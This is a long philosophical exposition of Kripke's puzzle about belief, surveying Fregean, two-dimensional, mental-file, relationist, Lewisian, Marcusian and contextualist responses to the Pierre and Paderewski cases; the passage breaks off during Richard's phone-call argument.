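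Senses of this kind vary between speakers, as Frege accepted. Kripke points out that someone who says "Many people are unaware that Cicero is Tully" is therefore not describing one fact that some people know and others don't, because different speakers express different propositions with "Cicero is Tully". The traditional argument for Frege also becomes hard to state. When Jones says "Cicero was bald, but Tully was not", we want to report his belief in the same words. But Jones gives the two names different senses and most of us do not, so our words do not have the content of his. Kripke suggests on Frege's behalf that we could find out Jones's two senses, coin names X and Y with those senses, and report that Jones believes X was bald and Y was not. A Fregean who treats Pierre in the same way avoids the contradiction, but must deny that most English speakers can report his beliefs in their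 own words.

A Fregean could look instead for senses that a whole community shares. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are the best candidates, since one is associated with the evening and the other with the morning. Kripke has doubts even about these. If a parent who knows that the two are one planet points to it one morning and tells a child that it is called "Hesperus", it is not clear that the parent has taught the word wrongly. By contrast, someone who tells a child that "cordate" means a creature with kidneys has done so, even if all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys. If a child can learn "Hesperus" properly without hearing about the evening, then the evening is not part of what the name contributes to a belief.

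In another version of the story, Pierre attaches the same descriptions to both names, because he takes England and Angleterre for two countries. A description theorist could insist that two names share a sense only if the speaker defines them by the same properties *in the same words*. Kripke agrees that this would block the puzzle, but nothing in the theory motivates it, and it would mean that no French name could translate "London". He raises a similar problem about comparing people. To find out whether two people attach the same properties to a name, we must translate the words they use for those properties, and the puzzle can arise again for those words. Frege thought senses were objective, so he could hardly say that there is no fact about whether two people share one.

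Perhaps senses aren't descriptions. Michael Dummett, a leading interpreter of Frege, denied that Frege took them to be descriptions. Kripke replies that Dummett himself explains a sense as a criterion that the referent satisfies. If only one thing can satisfy that criterion, it looks much like a description, even if English has no phrase for it.

Another suggestion is to include the name itself in the sense, so that Pierre thinks of one city as the bearer of "Londres" and of another as the bearer of "London". A supporter could point out that "Cicero is called 'Cicero'" is trivial and "Tully is called 'Cicero'" is not. Kripke offers a parallel with "alienist", an old word for a psychiatrist. Anyone who understands quotation marks knows that alienists are called "alienists", even without knowing what an alienist is, but may not know that psychiatrists are called "alienists". This difference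 does not show that the two words differ in meaning.

Peter's case is a more direct counterexample. He has one name, "Paderewski", which he thinks a pianist and a statesman share. Since the spelling is the same, the sense would have to include something about where he picked up each use of the name to distinguish them. Kripke is willing to count the chain of communication through which a name reaches a speaker as its sense, if "sense" means what determines the reference and not what gives the meaning. Several later theories also use the history of a name to explain some of what Frege explained with descriptions.

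### Two-dimensional content

The philosopher David Chalmers keeps Frege's idea that content should reflect what a thinker can work out by reasoning, but he does not identify content with a description. As *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains, the approach starts from the intuition that two names for one thing could have turned out to name different things. Pierre cannot rule out by reasoning alone that London and Londres are two cities.

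Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, builds two kinds of content, beginning with these definitions:

- A thought is *epistemically necessary* if some possible course of reasoning would conclusively justify it without relying on experience. It is *epistemically possible* if reasoning of that kind cannot rule it out.
- A *scenario* is an epistemic possibility with every detail filled in. Chalmers represents it as a possible world with one individual and one time marked as its centre, so that it also settles who and when the thinker is.
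- A scenario *verifies* a thought if reasoning alone rules out accepting that the scenario is actual while denying the thought. It *falsifies* a thought if reasoning alone rules out accepting both.
- The *epistemic intension* of a thought is the function that gives "true" for each scenario that verifies it and "false" for each that falsifies it.
- The *subjunctive intension* also assigns a truth value to each world, but it treats the world as a way things might have been, holding fixed what the thinker's words and concepts actually refer to.

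Chalmers illustrates the difference with a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. If I learned that my own world has always been like that, I should conclude that water is XYZ, so this scenario verifies the thought "water is XYZ". But the liquid around us is in fact H₂O, so if we consider the XYZ world only as a way things could have been, its oceans contain something that isn't water. Brogaard (2007), in *That May Be Jupiter*, calls the first kind of content a "Fregean" component and the second a "Russellian" one.

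The same definitions apply to Pierre. Roughly, in each scenario, the epistemic intension of his concept *Londres* picks out the city that the person at the centre heard about in France under that name. The epistemic intension of *London* picks out the city where that person now lives. These descriptions are rough because the intension depends on what Pierre ought to conclude if he accepted the scenario, whether or not he could put it into words. The subjunctive intension of both concepts picks out London in every scenario. Where the table has two cities, the person at the centre lives in London and heard about the other one.

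| Scenario | "Londres est jolie", epistemic | "London is not pretty", epistemic | "Londres est jolie", subjunctive | "London is not pretty", subjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city, and it is pretty | true | false | true | false |
| One city, and it is not pretty | false | true | false | true |
| Two cities: the one he heard about is pretty, his home is not | true | true | false | true |
| Two cities: his home is pretty, the one he heard about is not | false | false | true | false |

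In the subjunctive columns, the two thoughts never have the same truth value, so they contradict each other. In the epistemic columns, both are true in the third row, which is the situation Pierre thinks he is in. On this account, Pierre believes a contradiction in the subjunctive sense, but subjunctive content does not bear on whether he is reasoning well.

This view also gives the right result for the New York variant. If we add to the third row that New York is pretty, the resulting scenario verifies Pierre's French conditional, that if New York is pretty then Londres is, and his English belief that London is not pretty. But it falsifies the conclusion that New York is not pretty. The inference is therefore invalid at the level of epistemic content, which is why Pierre would commit a fallacy if he drew it.

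The same account covers Peter, because Chalmers assigns intensions to a thinker's particular thoughts and concepts, and two concepts can share a name. One of Peter's concepts picks out the man people in his musical circle talked about, and the other picks out the man he later heard about as a politician. In some scenarios, these are two different men. In *Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence*, Chalmers (2011) also uses sets of scenarios for degrees of belief.

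Kripke doubted that a description theorist could ever arrive at descriptions that contain no names. Chalmers's "canonical descriptions" also exclude most names and words for natural kinds, but he uses them to describe scenarios rather than to state what Pierre has in mind. They can include "I" and "now" to mark the centre of a scenario. He assumes an idealised language that can describe every scenario completely, which Pierre doesn't have to speak or understand. Someone who shares Kripke's doubts can still ask whether such a language is possible, but Chalmers's theory doesn't depend on what ordinary speakers can say about London.

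Williamson worries instead that Chalmers defines epistemic possibility by what reasoning can establish without experience, and that reports of such *a priori* knowledge raise the same puzzles as reports of belief. Suppose we define "metre" as the length of stick S and "metre*" as the length of stick S*, and the sticks are equally long, though we don't know it. We would say that we know a priori that S is one metre long, but not that S is one metre* long. If both words refer directly to the same length, and swapping them preserves truth, then either both knowledge claims are true or neither is.

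In a note about Salmon's view, Chalmers answers that even if "water is H₂O" and "H₂O is H₂O" express nearly the same proposition, and we can know this proposition a priori, no reasoning can justify the particular thought *water is H₂O* without experience. The definition depends on how a thinker could justify a given thought, not on reports of the form "she knows a priori that...". The answer seems right to me only as a defence of the definition, since it also confirms Williamson's other claim that these contents belong to an individual at a time, and so are not the meanings that a name carries as it passes from speaker to speaker.

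### Mental files

A *mental file* is a mental store of what a thinker takes to be information about one thing. Graeme Forbes, who called these files dossiers, used them to explain what the sense of a name could be. François Recanati has developed the idea into a general theory of thought about individuals. On Recanati's view, a file refers to a thing because the thinker gets information from that thing in a certain way, for instance by seeing it or by hearing about it under a name. Reference does not depend on how well the thing fits the information in the file, so a file full of mistakes about London can still be about London.

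For the same reason, two files can contain the same entries and still be two files. This explains the version of the case in which Pierre has learned "capital of England" and "home of the Queen" for both names, since he has filed the same information twice. Peter has two files that both carry the label "Paderewski". On Recanati's view, they differ because Peter opened them on different occasions and has never put them together. The label doesn't have to keep them apart, so his case is not as damaging here as it was for senses tied to words.

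Files also explain what Pierre can and cannot infer. A thinker can combine two entries in one file without a further premise that they concern the same thing. Pierre's "Londres" file contains the entry "pretty" and his "London" file "not pretty". No file contains both, so nothing prompts him to revise either.

Heck gives an example which suggests that people often have two files for one thing, as Pierre does. Heck looked out of the study window, saw a cat that looked very much like Joe, the household's indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe, who had escaped. Until then Heck was thinking of Joe in two ways, as that animal outside and as Joe. Heck adds that the same would be true even if recognition had been immediate, because one could still have sensibly wondered whether that animal was Joe. We recognise things all the time, so a theory of thought needs something like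 two files for ordinary cases as well as for Pierre's, which differs mainly in how long the two files have stayed separate.

### Coordination

Kit Fine, who calls his view *semantic relationism*, gets a similar result without senses. He agrees with Mill that "Cicero" and "Tully" each contribute only the man. But he thinks two uses of names can also be related in ways that do not follow from facts about each use alone. The two uses in "Cicero is Cicero" are *coordinated*, meaning that they represent the man as the same, while those in "Cicero is Tully" are not, although the man is the same. As a rough test, two uses are coordinated if no one who understands both could sensibly ask whether they are about one thing.

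On this view, the content of Pierre's French belief is that London, the city itself, is pretty, and the content of his English belief is that London is not pretty. A Millian would describe each belief the same way. But the beliefs are not coordinated, so Pierre does not represent a single city as both pretty and not pretty. If we count two beliefs as contradictory only when they are coordinated, he has no contradictory beliefs. The same is true of Peter, because sharing a spelling is not enough for coordination. His uses of "Paderewski" in talking about music are coordinated with each other, and so are his uses in talking about politics, but no musical use is coordinated with a political one.

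Relationism also suggests why it is so hard to report what Peter believes. A reporter who knows that there was only one Paderewski coordinates all their uses of the name. They can truly say that Peter believes Paderewski had musical talent, and on another occasion that Peter believes Paderewski had no musical talent. If they say both together, their two uses are coordinated, and the combined report seems to attribute coordinated beliefs to Peter. A relationist can therefore accept lines 5 and 6 of the numbered argument but reject line 7, which combines them. This is strange, because line 7 only joins the other two with "and". Relationists have to explain why joining two sentences about someone's beliefs can add a claim that is in neither.

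The proposal is close to Heck's, at least as an account of thought. Heck proposes that Fred's two beliefs about Twain have the same content but different connections to his other beliefs. Both proposals imply that two people could believe all the same Russellian propositions and still differ in what they can infer.

### Counting tokens instead of types

All these theories try to say what kind of belief Pierre has. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) propose dropping that question. They distinguish belief *tokens*, particular states in a particular mind, from belief *types*, such as "the belief that London is pretty", which many minds could share. They argue that a science of the mind needs tokens but not types.

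Their main example is a thought experiment about two virtual toddlers in a simulated world. Abby and Billy hear coyotes howling outside at night, and each opens a file for a new kind of monster. The next day Abby's grandmother takes her to a desert zoo, where Abby sees skinny-legged, dog-like animals and opens a second file, for a kind of sweet dog. These are also coyotes, so Abby is in Pierre's position. Later she sees wolves on television and puts them into her zoo file, which now covers two species that she takes for one.

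Oved and colleagues think it isn't useful to settle whether Abby believes that coyotes are monsters or that they are sweet dogs. Someone who can see the whole simulation can list Abby's files, trace what caused them, and watch them merge and split as she learns. Children routinely make such mistakes, so Oved and colleagues see nothing pathological in a case like Pierre's.

Kripke would say that this avoids his question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Oved and colleagues would presumably agree and say that the question isn't worth answering. This view is reasonable for someone building a model of Abby but less satisfactory for other purposes. Williamson's example "How many people know that gorse has yellow flowers?" is an ordinary question, and answering it means counting people who have something in common. Even with a complete list of tokens, we would not know which of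 them to count.

### A report about someone's birthday

Williamson's first objection to Frege concerns the pronoun "I". Suppose he says to someone:

"You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955."

Williamson was born on that date. Suppose that his listener was not. If any expression has a Fregean sense, "I" does, since everyone has a special way of thinking of themselves as themselves. On the simplest Fregean theory, the words after "that" contribute their senses to the belief reported, so Williamson is attributing to his listener a belief that contains this first-person way of thinking. But when the listener thinks in that way, they think of themselves. The report would then attribute to the listener a false belief about their own birthday.

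The sentence never means that. Williamson insists that he cannot hear this reading, even as one to consider and reject. He also sees no linguistic reason to treat "I" as an exception. He makes a similar point against the claim that Penny, who knows one shrub as "furze" and as "gorse", has private senses for the two words. When we report her beliefs, the words mean what we mean by them. We often don't know exactly what she means, and the word "yellow" in our report would still be meaningful if she had never learned it.

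Fregeans can reply that a report need not reproduce the believer's sense. It may be enough that the listener has a belief about the same man and date, under a sense suitably related to the speaker's. Chalmers defends a Fregean theory of reports in *Propositions and Attitude Ascriptions* (2011). Balaguer presents another in *Indexical propositions and de re belief ascriptions* (2005), which he says can handle words like "I" and solve the London and Paderewski puzzles. Williamson regards readings of this sort as convoluted. They avoid the absurd result but weaken the original case for Frege, which relied on the idea that we learn from a report about Lois Lane which sense she has in mind. If many different senses are close enough, the Fregean must explain why her sense for Clark Kent is not.

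Heck's distinction between belief and belief reports offers a better reply. The nature of beliefs is a question for psychology, the meaning of sentences about beliefs is a question for linguistics, and the answers may not match. If they don't, the birthday report is evidence only about the verb "believe", and senses could still be the right way to describe Pierre's thinking. Williamson directs his remaining objections at this retreat.

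### Penny changes her mind

Suppose, then, that senses are for describing thought from the inside. Restricting the theory to first-person reports isn't enough, because Penny can puzzle over her own case. She may wonder whether furze is gorse and, if it is, whether her belief that furze has yellow flowers is also a belief that gorse does. So the Fregean has to stop using ordinary belief reports and introduce a new attitude that Penny bears directly to senses. Let F be the sense that "furze" now has for her, and G the sense that "gorse" now has for her. She has the new attitude to the thought that combines F with having yellow flowers but not to the thought that combines G with having yellow flowers, which so far raises no puzzle.

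Now Penny considers whether to accept that furze is gorse. Williamson assumes that if she accepts it, the two words will come to have the same sense for her. At least one sense must then change, and since neither word has priority, presumably both change to a new sense, H. To decide what to believe, Penny has to consider what her beliefs would be afterwards, but these would contain H, which none of her present words expresses. It is not clear how she could think about H before making the change she is deliberating about. This difficulty does not arise in ordinary English, where we can say that if she accepts the identity, she will believe that furze is gorse.

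The weak point is the assumption that the senses change, since on Chalmers's account they need not. An epistemic intension gives a truth value for every scenario that reasoning alone leaves open, including those that Penny later rules out by experience. When she learns that furze is gorse, she discards the scenarios with two kinds of shrub, but *furze* and *gorse* still pick out different things there. She can consider the discovery in advance, using the contents she already has. A defender of files can similarly say that accepting an identity may link two files, so that information passes between them, without merging them. After some years Penny may no longer keep them apart, and perhaps there is then a new sense, but she will have finished deliberating by that time.

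Williamson also observes that testimony carries knowledge between people, and memory carries it between earlier and later states of one person, even when the senses they attach to words differ. The content that is carried over is likely to be coarse-grained, which is a problem for a theory that has only fine-grained private senses. Chalmers's theory also has subjunctive content, which Penny can share with her earlier self and with a botanist who has never heard the word "furze".

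### Pat, and the number of her files

Pat is a harder case. She too learned "furze" and "gorse" separately, from samples of the same kind of plant, but she no longer remembers how. She recognises furze and gorse by exactly the same features and equally well, and would describe them identically. She has only a slight worry that somebody may have taught her the words from two species that look alike, so she is slightly more confident that furze is furze than that furze is gorse.

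By Frege's standard, this difference in confidence is enough for a difference in sense. But only the words distinguish furze from gorse in Pat's mind. A Fregean could treat the words as part of the senses. Williamson objects that we already have the words and their public meanings, so senses distinguished by words would explain nothing further.

Chalmers can still separate Pat's concepts with a scenario in which her teachers used two lookalike shrubs. *Furze* picks out the shrub from which she got the concept she expresses with "furze", and similarly for *gorse*. Pat needn't have this description in mind. But she has forgotten everything else about the two occasions, so it is hard to see how she could work out from a scenario which shrub is which, except by tracing the words or the concepts themselves. This gives some support to Williamson's charge of redundancy.

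The theory of files handles Pat's case better at first. Pat has two files with the same entries. Having two words isn't essential, since Peter could be in her state with the single word "Paderewski" if he forgot everything that distinguishes his two men. But if the files are exactly alike except that there are two of them, it is no longer clear why we should call this a difference in content. Fine and Heck can instead say that Pat has two thoughts with the same content and does not fully treat them as thoughts about one thing. Pat's case is therefore a reason to prefer their version of the view to one on which Pierre's beliefs differ in sense.

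It is also unclear whether Pat has two closely linked files or one file with two labels and a doubt attached to it, and she cannot find out by introspection. Frege explained a rational person's conflicting attitudes by a difference in sense that the person could grasp, so he needed senses to be accessible to the thinker. If thinkers can be wrong about whether they are using one file or two, a version of his puzzle can arise for the files. Someone could wonder whether the file she is using now is the one she used this morning.

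The best reply is that people think with files and hardly ever about them, so Pat doesn't need to know how many she has. The number depends on how she reasons. Suppose she hears that furze has yellow flowers and that gorse burns easily. She has one file if she concludes, without a further premise, that some shrub has yellow flowers and burns easily, and two if she doesn't. Pierre never makes the corresponding inference about London, so he clearly has two files. Pat would make it almost every time, but with slightly less confidence than if she had heard "furze" twice. Since confidence comes in degrees and the number of files doesn't, there may be no definite answer in her case.

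## The view that Pierre lacks the beliefs he seems to express

Salmon and the Fregeans disagree about what Pierre's two sentences express, but both assume that he believes what the sentences express. Several philosophers reject this assumption. David Lewis's view is the most surprising, because he accepts both the report that Pierre believes that London is pretty and the report that Pierre believes that London is not pretty. But Lewis holds that Pierre believes neither the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses nor the one that "London is not pretty" expresses.

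### Worlds that fit Pierre's beliefs

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepted both reports and also accepted that Pierre is not inconsistent. He did not claim to have a full solution, partly because some of the ideas he would have used belonged to his colleague Robert Stalnaker. He argued instead that the puzzle refutes a simple and attractive analysis of belief reports, which has three parts:

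- "Pierre believes that London is pretty" ascribes to him a belief whose object is the proposition that "London is pretty" actually expresses.
- This proposition is true at exactly those possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) where London itself is pretty.
- Beliefs are inconsistent with each other if there is no possible world where their objects are all true.

London cannot be both pretty and not pretty in the same world, so the analysis makes Pierre inconsistent. Lewis considered Pierre's beliefs one at a time to argue that the first part was wrong.

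In one possible world, the English beautified Bristol and renamed it "Londer". The French called it "Londres", and everything they said about its beauty was true. London decayed into slums, and nobody in France had any reason to mention it to Pierre. He heard about Bristol and later moved to London, and everything looked to him just as it does in the real world. If someone showed him all of this and claimed that it was the real world, he would find nothing that conflicts with his beliefs. But London is ugly there, so the proposition that London is pretty is false in a world where everything he believes is true, and he therefore can't believe it.

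The table lists this world and two others. In all three, Pierre has heard of a pretty city called "Londres" and lives in an ugly one that he and his neighbours call "London". Lewis described the first and last worlds, but said only that one could construct a world like the second.

| Pretty city he heard of | Ugly city he lives in | London itself | Proposition that London is pretty | Proposition that London is not pretty |
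|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | London | ugly | false | true |
| London | Manchester | pretty | true | false |
| Bristol | Manchester | does not exist | false | false |

All three worlds fit Pierre's beliefs, so his beliefs are consistent. Neither proposition about London is true in all three, so he believes neither. The real world is not in the table, because in the real world the city he heard about is the city he lives in.

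Chalmers used a similar list of scenarios and concluded that each of Pierre's thoughts has two kinds of content. Lewis needs only one kind, but he changes the account of belief reports by denying that the words after "that" express the object of the belief.

Lewis thought the simple analysis fails because it credits people with knowledge of essences. The essence of London is the property that London has in every world where it exists and that nothing else has in any world. To believe the proposition that London is pretty, Pierre would have to rule out every world where the thing with that property is not pretty, whatever that thing looked like to him. He can't do this, because his belief is about whatever plays a certain role in his life, such as being the city the French told him about, and Bristol could have played that role. The same is true of people who have never been confused about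 London, so the analysis would fail even without Pierre's case.

One might object that the Bristol world doesn't fit Pierre's beliefs, since he believes that London is pretty, and in that world it isn't. Lewis replied with a dilemma. If the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings, the objection may succeed. But then there is no reason to expect a great logician to notice his contradictory beliefs, because logic doesn't help him find a contradiction that depends partly on things outside his head. If content depends only on what is in the head, the Bristol world does fit Pierre's beliefs, and "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is not purely a description of his psychology. Someone exactly like him on a distant planet, with no connection to our London, would not believe that London is pretty.

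Salmon in effect chooses the first option. He and Lewis agree that Pierre's logic is faultless, but they disagree about whether the contents of beliefs should reflect this.

### What the sentences would say in other worlds

Stalnaker proposed a way to get from a sentence to a proposition that Pierre could believe. For each possible world, we work out what the sentence would mean if the people there used it, then check whether that is true in the same world. The worlds where it is true make up the sentence's *diagonal proposition*. The name comes from a grid in which each row is a world where the sentence is used and each column is a world where its truth is checked. Along the diagonal, the two worlds are the same.

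In the Bristol world, the French use "Londres est jolie" to say that Bristol is pretty, and Pierre's neighbours use "London is not pretty" to talk about the slums around them. Both sentences are true in that world and in the table's other two. Their diagonal propositions are therefore compatible, although the propositions they actually express contradict each other.

The method also applies to Frege's problem. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" actually expresses something that could not have been false, but its diagonal proposition is false in worlds where people gave the names to two planets. An astronomer who discovers that they are one planet rules out those worlds. 3:16 AM's *Jeffrey King and Felicitous Underspecifications* describes Stalnaker's account as implying that no single proposition is both necessary and a posteriori (knowable only through experience).

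This method is harder to apply to belief reports. Suppose an English reporter says that Pierre believes that London is pretty. In every world in the table, Pierre's neighbours use "London" for the ugly city where he lives, so "London is pretty" would be false if they said it. Pierre therefore rejects the diagonal proposition of the reporter's words "London is pretty". To get the right result, we have to use the French sentence, even though the report is in English. Peter's case requires a further refinement, because he both accepts and rejects "Paderewski had musical talent". The method has to start from his particular uses of the sentence, which could have been about two different men.

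Examples that involve no mistaken identity give some support to Lewis's separation of reports from the objects of belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a detective who believes that each villager might be the murderer. We can say of each villager that the detective believes that person might be the murderer, although she has met none of them and doesn't know how many there are. It would be odd if she had a mental file for each one. Schwarz suggests that philosophers who believe in a special kind of thought about individuals should probably accept that such reports can be true of people who have no such thoughts.

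The separation also faces the objection that "believes that" and "believes the proposition that" mean the same. Lewis replied that they might, but that if so, "believes the proposition that London is pretty" doesn't mean "has a belief whose object is the proposition that 'London is pretty' expresses". This is an awkward consequence. Michael McGlone, in *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, agrees that the reply works, but argues that a small variant of the objection gives significant reason to doubt Lewis's view. He thinks neither Lewis nor Stalnaker has answered the variant persuasively, and that it also bears on the wider theory that the objects of belief and assertion are sets of possible worlds.

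An everyday inference raises a difficulty for Lewis. A guidebook says that London is pretty, and Pierre believes that London is pretty, so Pierre believes something that the guidebook says. This looks obviously valid. But if what the guidebook says is the proposition its sentence expresses, Lewis has to deny that Pierre believes it. He could reply that reports of what books say are as loose as reports of what people believe, but then he would have to give up the simple analysis for "says" as well as for "believes", and perhaps for "It is true that London is pretty" too.

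### Marcus on believing the impossible

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, a Millian about names, denied that Pierre believes everything he assents to. She held that nobody can believe something impossible, just as nobody can know something false. She therefore restricted the disquotation principle to cases where what the speaker assents to is possible.

Pierre assents to "London is not Londres", which could not be true, but according to Marcus he has never believed it. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, quotes her as saying that on learning of such an identity she would say that she had been wrong to claim the belief, not that she had changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024) adds that Pierre may have believed something similar that could be true, for instance that "Londres" names a pretty city and "London" does not.

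Marcus denies Pierre fewer beliefs than Lewis does. London could be pretty or not, so she accepts that Pierre believes it is pretty and also believes it isn't. She denies only that he believes the conjunction, which Salmon says he does believe. She compared him to someone who believes of each lottery ticket that it will lose but does not believe that they all will. The comparison is not very close, since the lottery player is slightly unsure about each ticket and Pierre need not be unsure of either belief.

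Olsson objects that Pierre is then hardly better off. He still has two beliefs that can't both be true, and Kripke's puzzle was about how a faultless reasoner could have those. Olsson proposes a stronger principle, that there must be a possible world where *everything* a person believes is true. Pierre would then lack at least one of the two beliefs, but nothing in the story settles which. If we counted each assent as a belief when it was compatible with what the speaker already believed, someone who said "Cicero was bald" before "Tully was not bald" would have a different belief from someone who said the same things in the opposite order. Olsson concludes that no simple rule leads from assent to belief, and keeps the stronger principle. But Kripke gave good reasons for ascribing each belief to Pierre, and adopting the principle doesn't rebut them.

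Marcus's main argument was that beliefs are supposed to guide us towards our ends, and a belief in something impossible could only make our behaviour incoherent. But Pierre behaves sensibly. Mark Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, replies that behaviour depends both on what a thinker believes and on how the thinker is in contact with the things the belief is about. He adapts Aesop's fable of a dog carrying meat across a stream on a plank. To carry two things, this dog usually drops the first, fetches the second, puts it on top of the first and picks up both. When it sees its meat reflected in the water, it drops the meat on the plank to fetch what looks like another piece. It plans to put the meat on top of that same meat, and so believes that it will. Yet the plan makes sense, given that the dog knows the meat in one way by taste and touch and in another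 by sight.

Marcus thought that philosophers allow for impossible beliefs only because they treat belief as inner assent to sentences. The example of the dog is a good reply, since a dog has no sentences to assent to.

### Errors in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test for Marcus's view than Pierre's case is, because mathematical truths are necessary, so every mathematical falsehood is impossible. In *Thinking Impossible Things*, Lindström mentions the continuum hypothesis, according to which no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Some mathematicians believe it and others believe that it is false. Since the hypothesis is either necessarily true or necessarily false, one group believes something impossible. On Marcus's view, that group does not have the belief, and at present nobody may be able to say which group it is.

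Smaller errors are also a problem. Suppose a caretaker multiplies 3 by 17, gets 61, and puts out 61 chairs for three rows of 17. The natural explanation is that he believed 3 times 17 is 61. Marcus could say that he believed something possible about the numerals, such as that "3 × 17" and "61" name the same number. That would explain what he wrote down, but it is a less convincing account of a child who makes the same mistake by counting chairs, without written numerals.

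Marcus could also say that the caretaker only thought he believed that 3 times 17 is 61. Richard points out that this can't help. If it is impossible that 3 times 17 is 61, and nobody can believe an impossibility, then it is impossible that the caretaker believes it. So in thinking he believed it, he would be believing something impossible.

Lindström adapts an argument from Roy Sorensen against Marcus's thesis that, necessarily, whatever anyone believes is possible. Marcus had opponents who believed that this thesis is false. If she was right, what they believed is possible, so the thesis could have been false. But the thesis is a claim about what is necessary, and on the usual logic of necessity, such a claim is false if it could have been false. Marcus could avoid this conclusion by saying that her opponents did not really disbelieve the thesis, but then it would be hard to say what she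 was arguing with them about. Lindström's own models of belief include impossible scenarios as well as possible ones, an approach philosophers have also used to model degrees of belief.

By 1990 Marcus was presenting her thesis as a proposal to revise the concept of belief, no longer as a description of it. This makes the thesis harder to refute by pointing to what people ordinarily say, but then we need to know what the revision would gain us. Brown (1991), in *Believing the Impossible*, argues that if her defence succeeded, it would justify rejecting many ordinary belief reports. He thinks it fails but contains something correct and important. One point in her favour is that she treats assent as only one sign of belief among many. If someone sincerely assents to a sentence but regularly acts as if it were false, we may reasonably doubt that they believe it. But this doesn't apply to Pierre,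 whose actions fit both sentences he accepts.

### Restricting translation

In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Constantinescu defends the more modest response of keeping disquotation but refusing to translate Pierre's "Londres" as "London". If Pierre learned the truth, he might exclaim "Incroyable! Après tout, Londres est London!" The standard translation, "Incredible! After all, London is London!", would make him sound like a fool. Constantinescu concludes that when a speaker doesn't know how his two vocabularies correspond, a translation must preserve the cognitive content of what he says as well as its truth value.

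The philosopher Laurence Goldstein (2007), in *Kripke, Pierre and Constantinescu*, called this a desperate solution. He argued that Pierre's exclamation is short for "What I used to call 'Londres' is London", and that a translator leaves words in quotation marks as they are. So the example gives no reason to stop translating "Londres" elsewhere. Goldstein proposed asking Pierre what he means by "London is not pretty". He might mean that London isn't pretty, judging by the neighbourhoods he has seen, which doesn't contradict anything he said in France. If he insists that he means the whole city, he is bad at induction, because he is generalising from a few ugly streets.

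Constantinescu (2007), in *Translating Kripke's Pierre*, replied that quotation marks do not always prevent translation. We would translate a French sentence about the city "we now call 'Londres'" with "London" inside the quotation marks. He also gave an example that does not seem to be about names, in which Pierre says he has just discovered that one can be in Londres and in London at the same time. If Pierre's statement contains a hidden quotation, then so does "I like ice cream", which we could expand to "I like what I call 'ice cream'".

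Goldstein answered in *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* that the sentence about Londres and London is about one city under two names. To translate it for someone who speaks only Irish, he would have to write something like "the place called 'Londres' in French and the place called 'London' in English". A translator, like anyone who reports a belief, has to look beyond the speaker's words to what he probably means. We should therefore report either that Pierre believes the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty, or that he believes the whole city is. If both of his beliefs are about the whole city, Goldstein says, they are inconsistent because Pierre reasoned badly from his evidence. Goldstein later concluded in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* that people should form beliefs more carefully.

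Goldstein is right that people often put their beliefs into words only roughly, but the puzzle does not depend on this. Suppose instead that Pierre read in a French atlas that Londres has several million inhabitants, and an English neighbour he has every reason to trust tells him that London has fewer than a million. Both beliefs are about the whole city, and he did not get either by generalising from a few streets.

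Constantinescu's restriction is also difficult to state. It applies when a speaker doesn't know how the names correspond, but Pierre's friends in Paris who speak no English don't know this either. If the restriction applies to them, we can't report in English that any of them believes that London is pretty. If it applies only to people who have learned both names, then the correct translation of what Pierre said in France depends on whether he later learned English. Kripke raised this same objection to denying that Pierre had the belief.

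No restriction on translation helps with Peter, so anyone who wants to block the puzzle in his case has to restrict disquotation. Robert Brandom proposed doing this for proper names. He compared names to pronouns such as "it", which refer to whatever an earlier word in the conversation referred to. Two uses of "it" may refer to the same thing or to different things, and we can't tell which from the word alone. Similarly, Peter's uses of "Paderewski" trace back to one man through two chains of earlier uses, and he can't discover this by thinking about the name.

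Jacobson-Horowitz (2005), in *Disquotation and Proper Names*, objects that this explains why Peter doesn't know there was only one Paderewski, which no one disputes, but not why we can't report his beliefs in his own words. Each of his statements is ordinary by itself, so if disquotation fails for them, it should fail for every statement that contains a name. Jacobson-Horowitz accepts that it does, and supports this with Brian Loar's variant of the puzzle, in which Pierre likes what he sees of London and says in English that it is pretty. He now seems to have two beliefs, as different for him as a belief about Paris and a belief about Rio, but disquotation and translation give us the same report for both. If so, a report can be correct by our ordinary standards and still not give the content of the belief it reports, as Lewis held.

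## Whether belief reports shift with context or mislead us

We naturally say that Pierre believes that London is pretty when we think about his French, and deny it when we think about his English. Philosophers who accept Mill's view of names have explained these conflicting judgements in two ways. Contextualists hold that each judgement can be correct in its own conversation. Williamson holds that the report means the same in every conversation, and that people misjudge it in cases like this one because they rely on quick rules.

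### The unspoken part of a report

In 1989 the philosophers Mark Crimmins and John Perry proposed that a belief report is partly about something the speaker doesn't mention. "It is raining" usually concerns a particular place, although no word in it names one. Similarly, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" concerns one of Pierre's ideas of London, which they called *notions*. The report is true if he believes the proposition through that notion, and the conversation determines which notion it is.

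The name used in a belief report often helps to determine which of the believer's notions the report concerns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people may associate different names for one thing with different normal notions of it. If we replace "Superman" with "Clark" in a report about Lois, the name still contributes only the man to what the report says, but the report now concerns a different notion of hers.

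A case that Mark Richard published in 1983 raises the same issue without any names. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which replaces the original phone booth with mobile phones, a man is talking to a woman on the phone. Through his window he sees a woman in the street, also on the phone, and somebody creeping up behind her. She is the woman he is talking to, but this doesn't occur to him. He might open the window and shout, but he gives no warning over the phone. It seems he could truly say to the woman on the phone, "I do not believe that you are in danger." Richard argued that he could not:

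1. Looking at the street, the man can truly say, "I believe that she is in danger."
2. The woman can therefore truly say, "The person watching me believes that I am in danger."
3. So the man can truly say into the phone, "The person watching you believes that you are in danger."
4. He is the person watching her. So he can truly say into the phone, "I believe that you are in danger."

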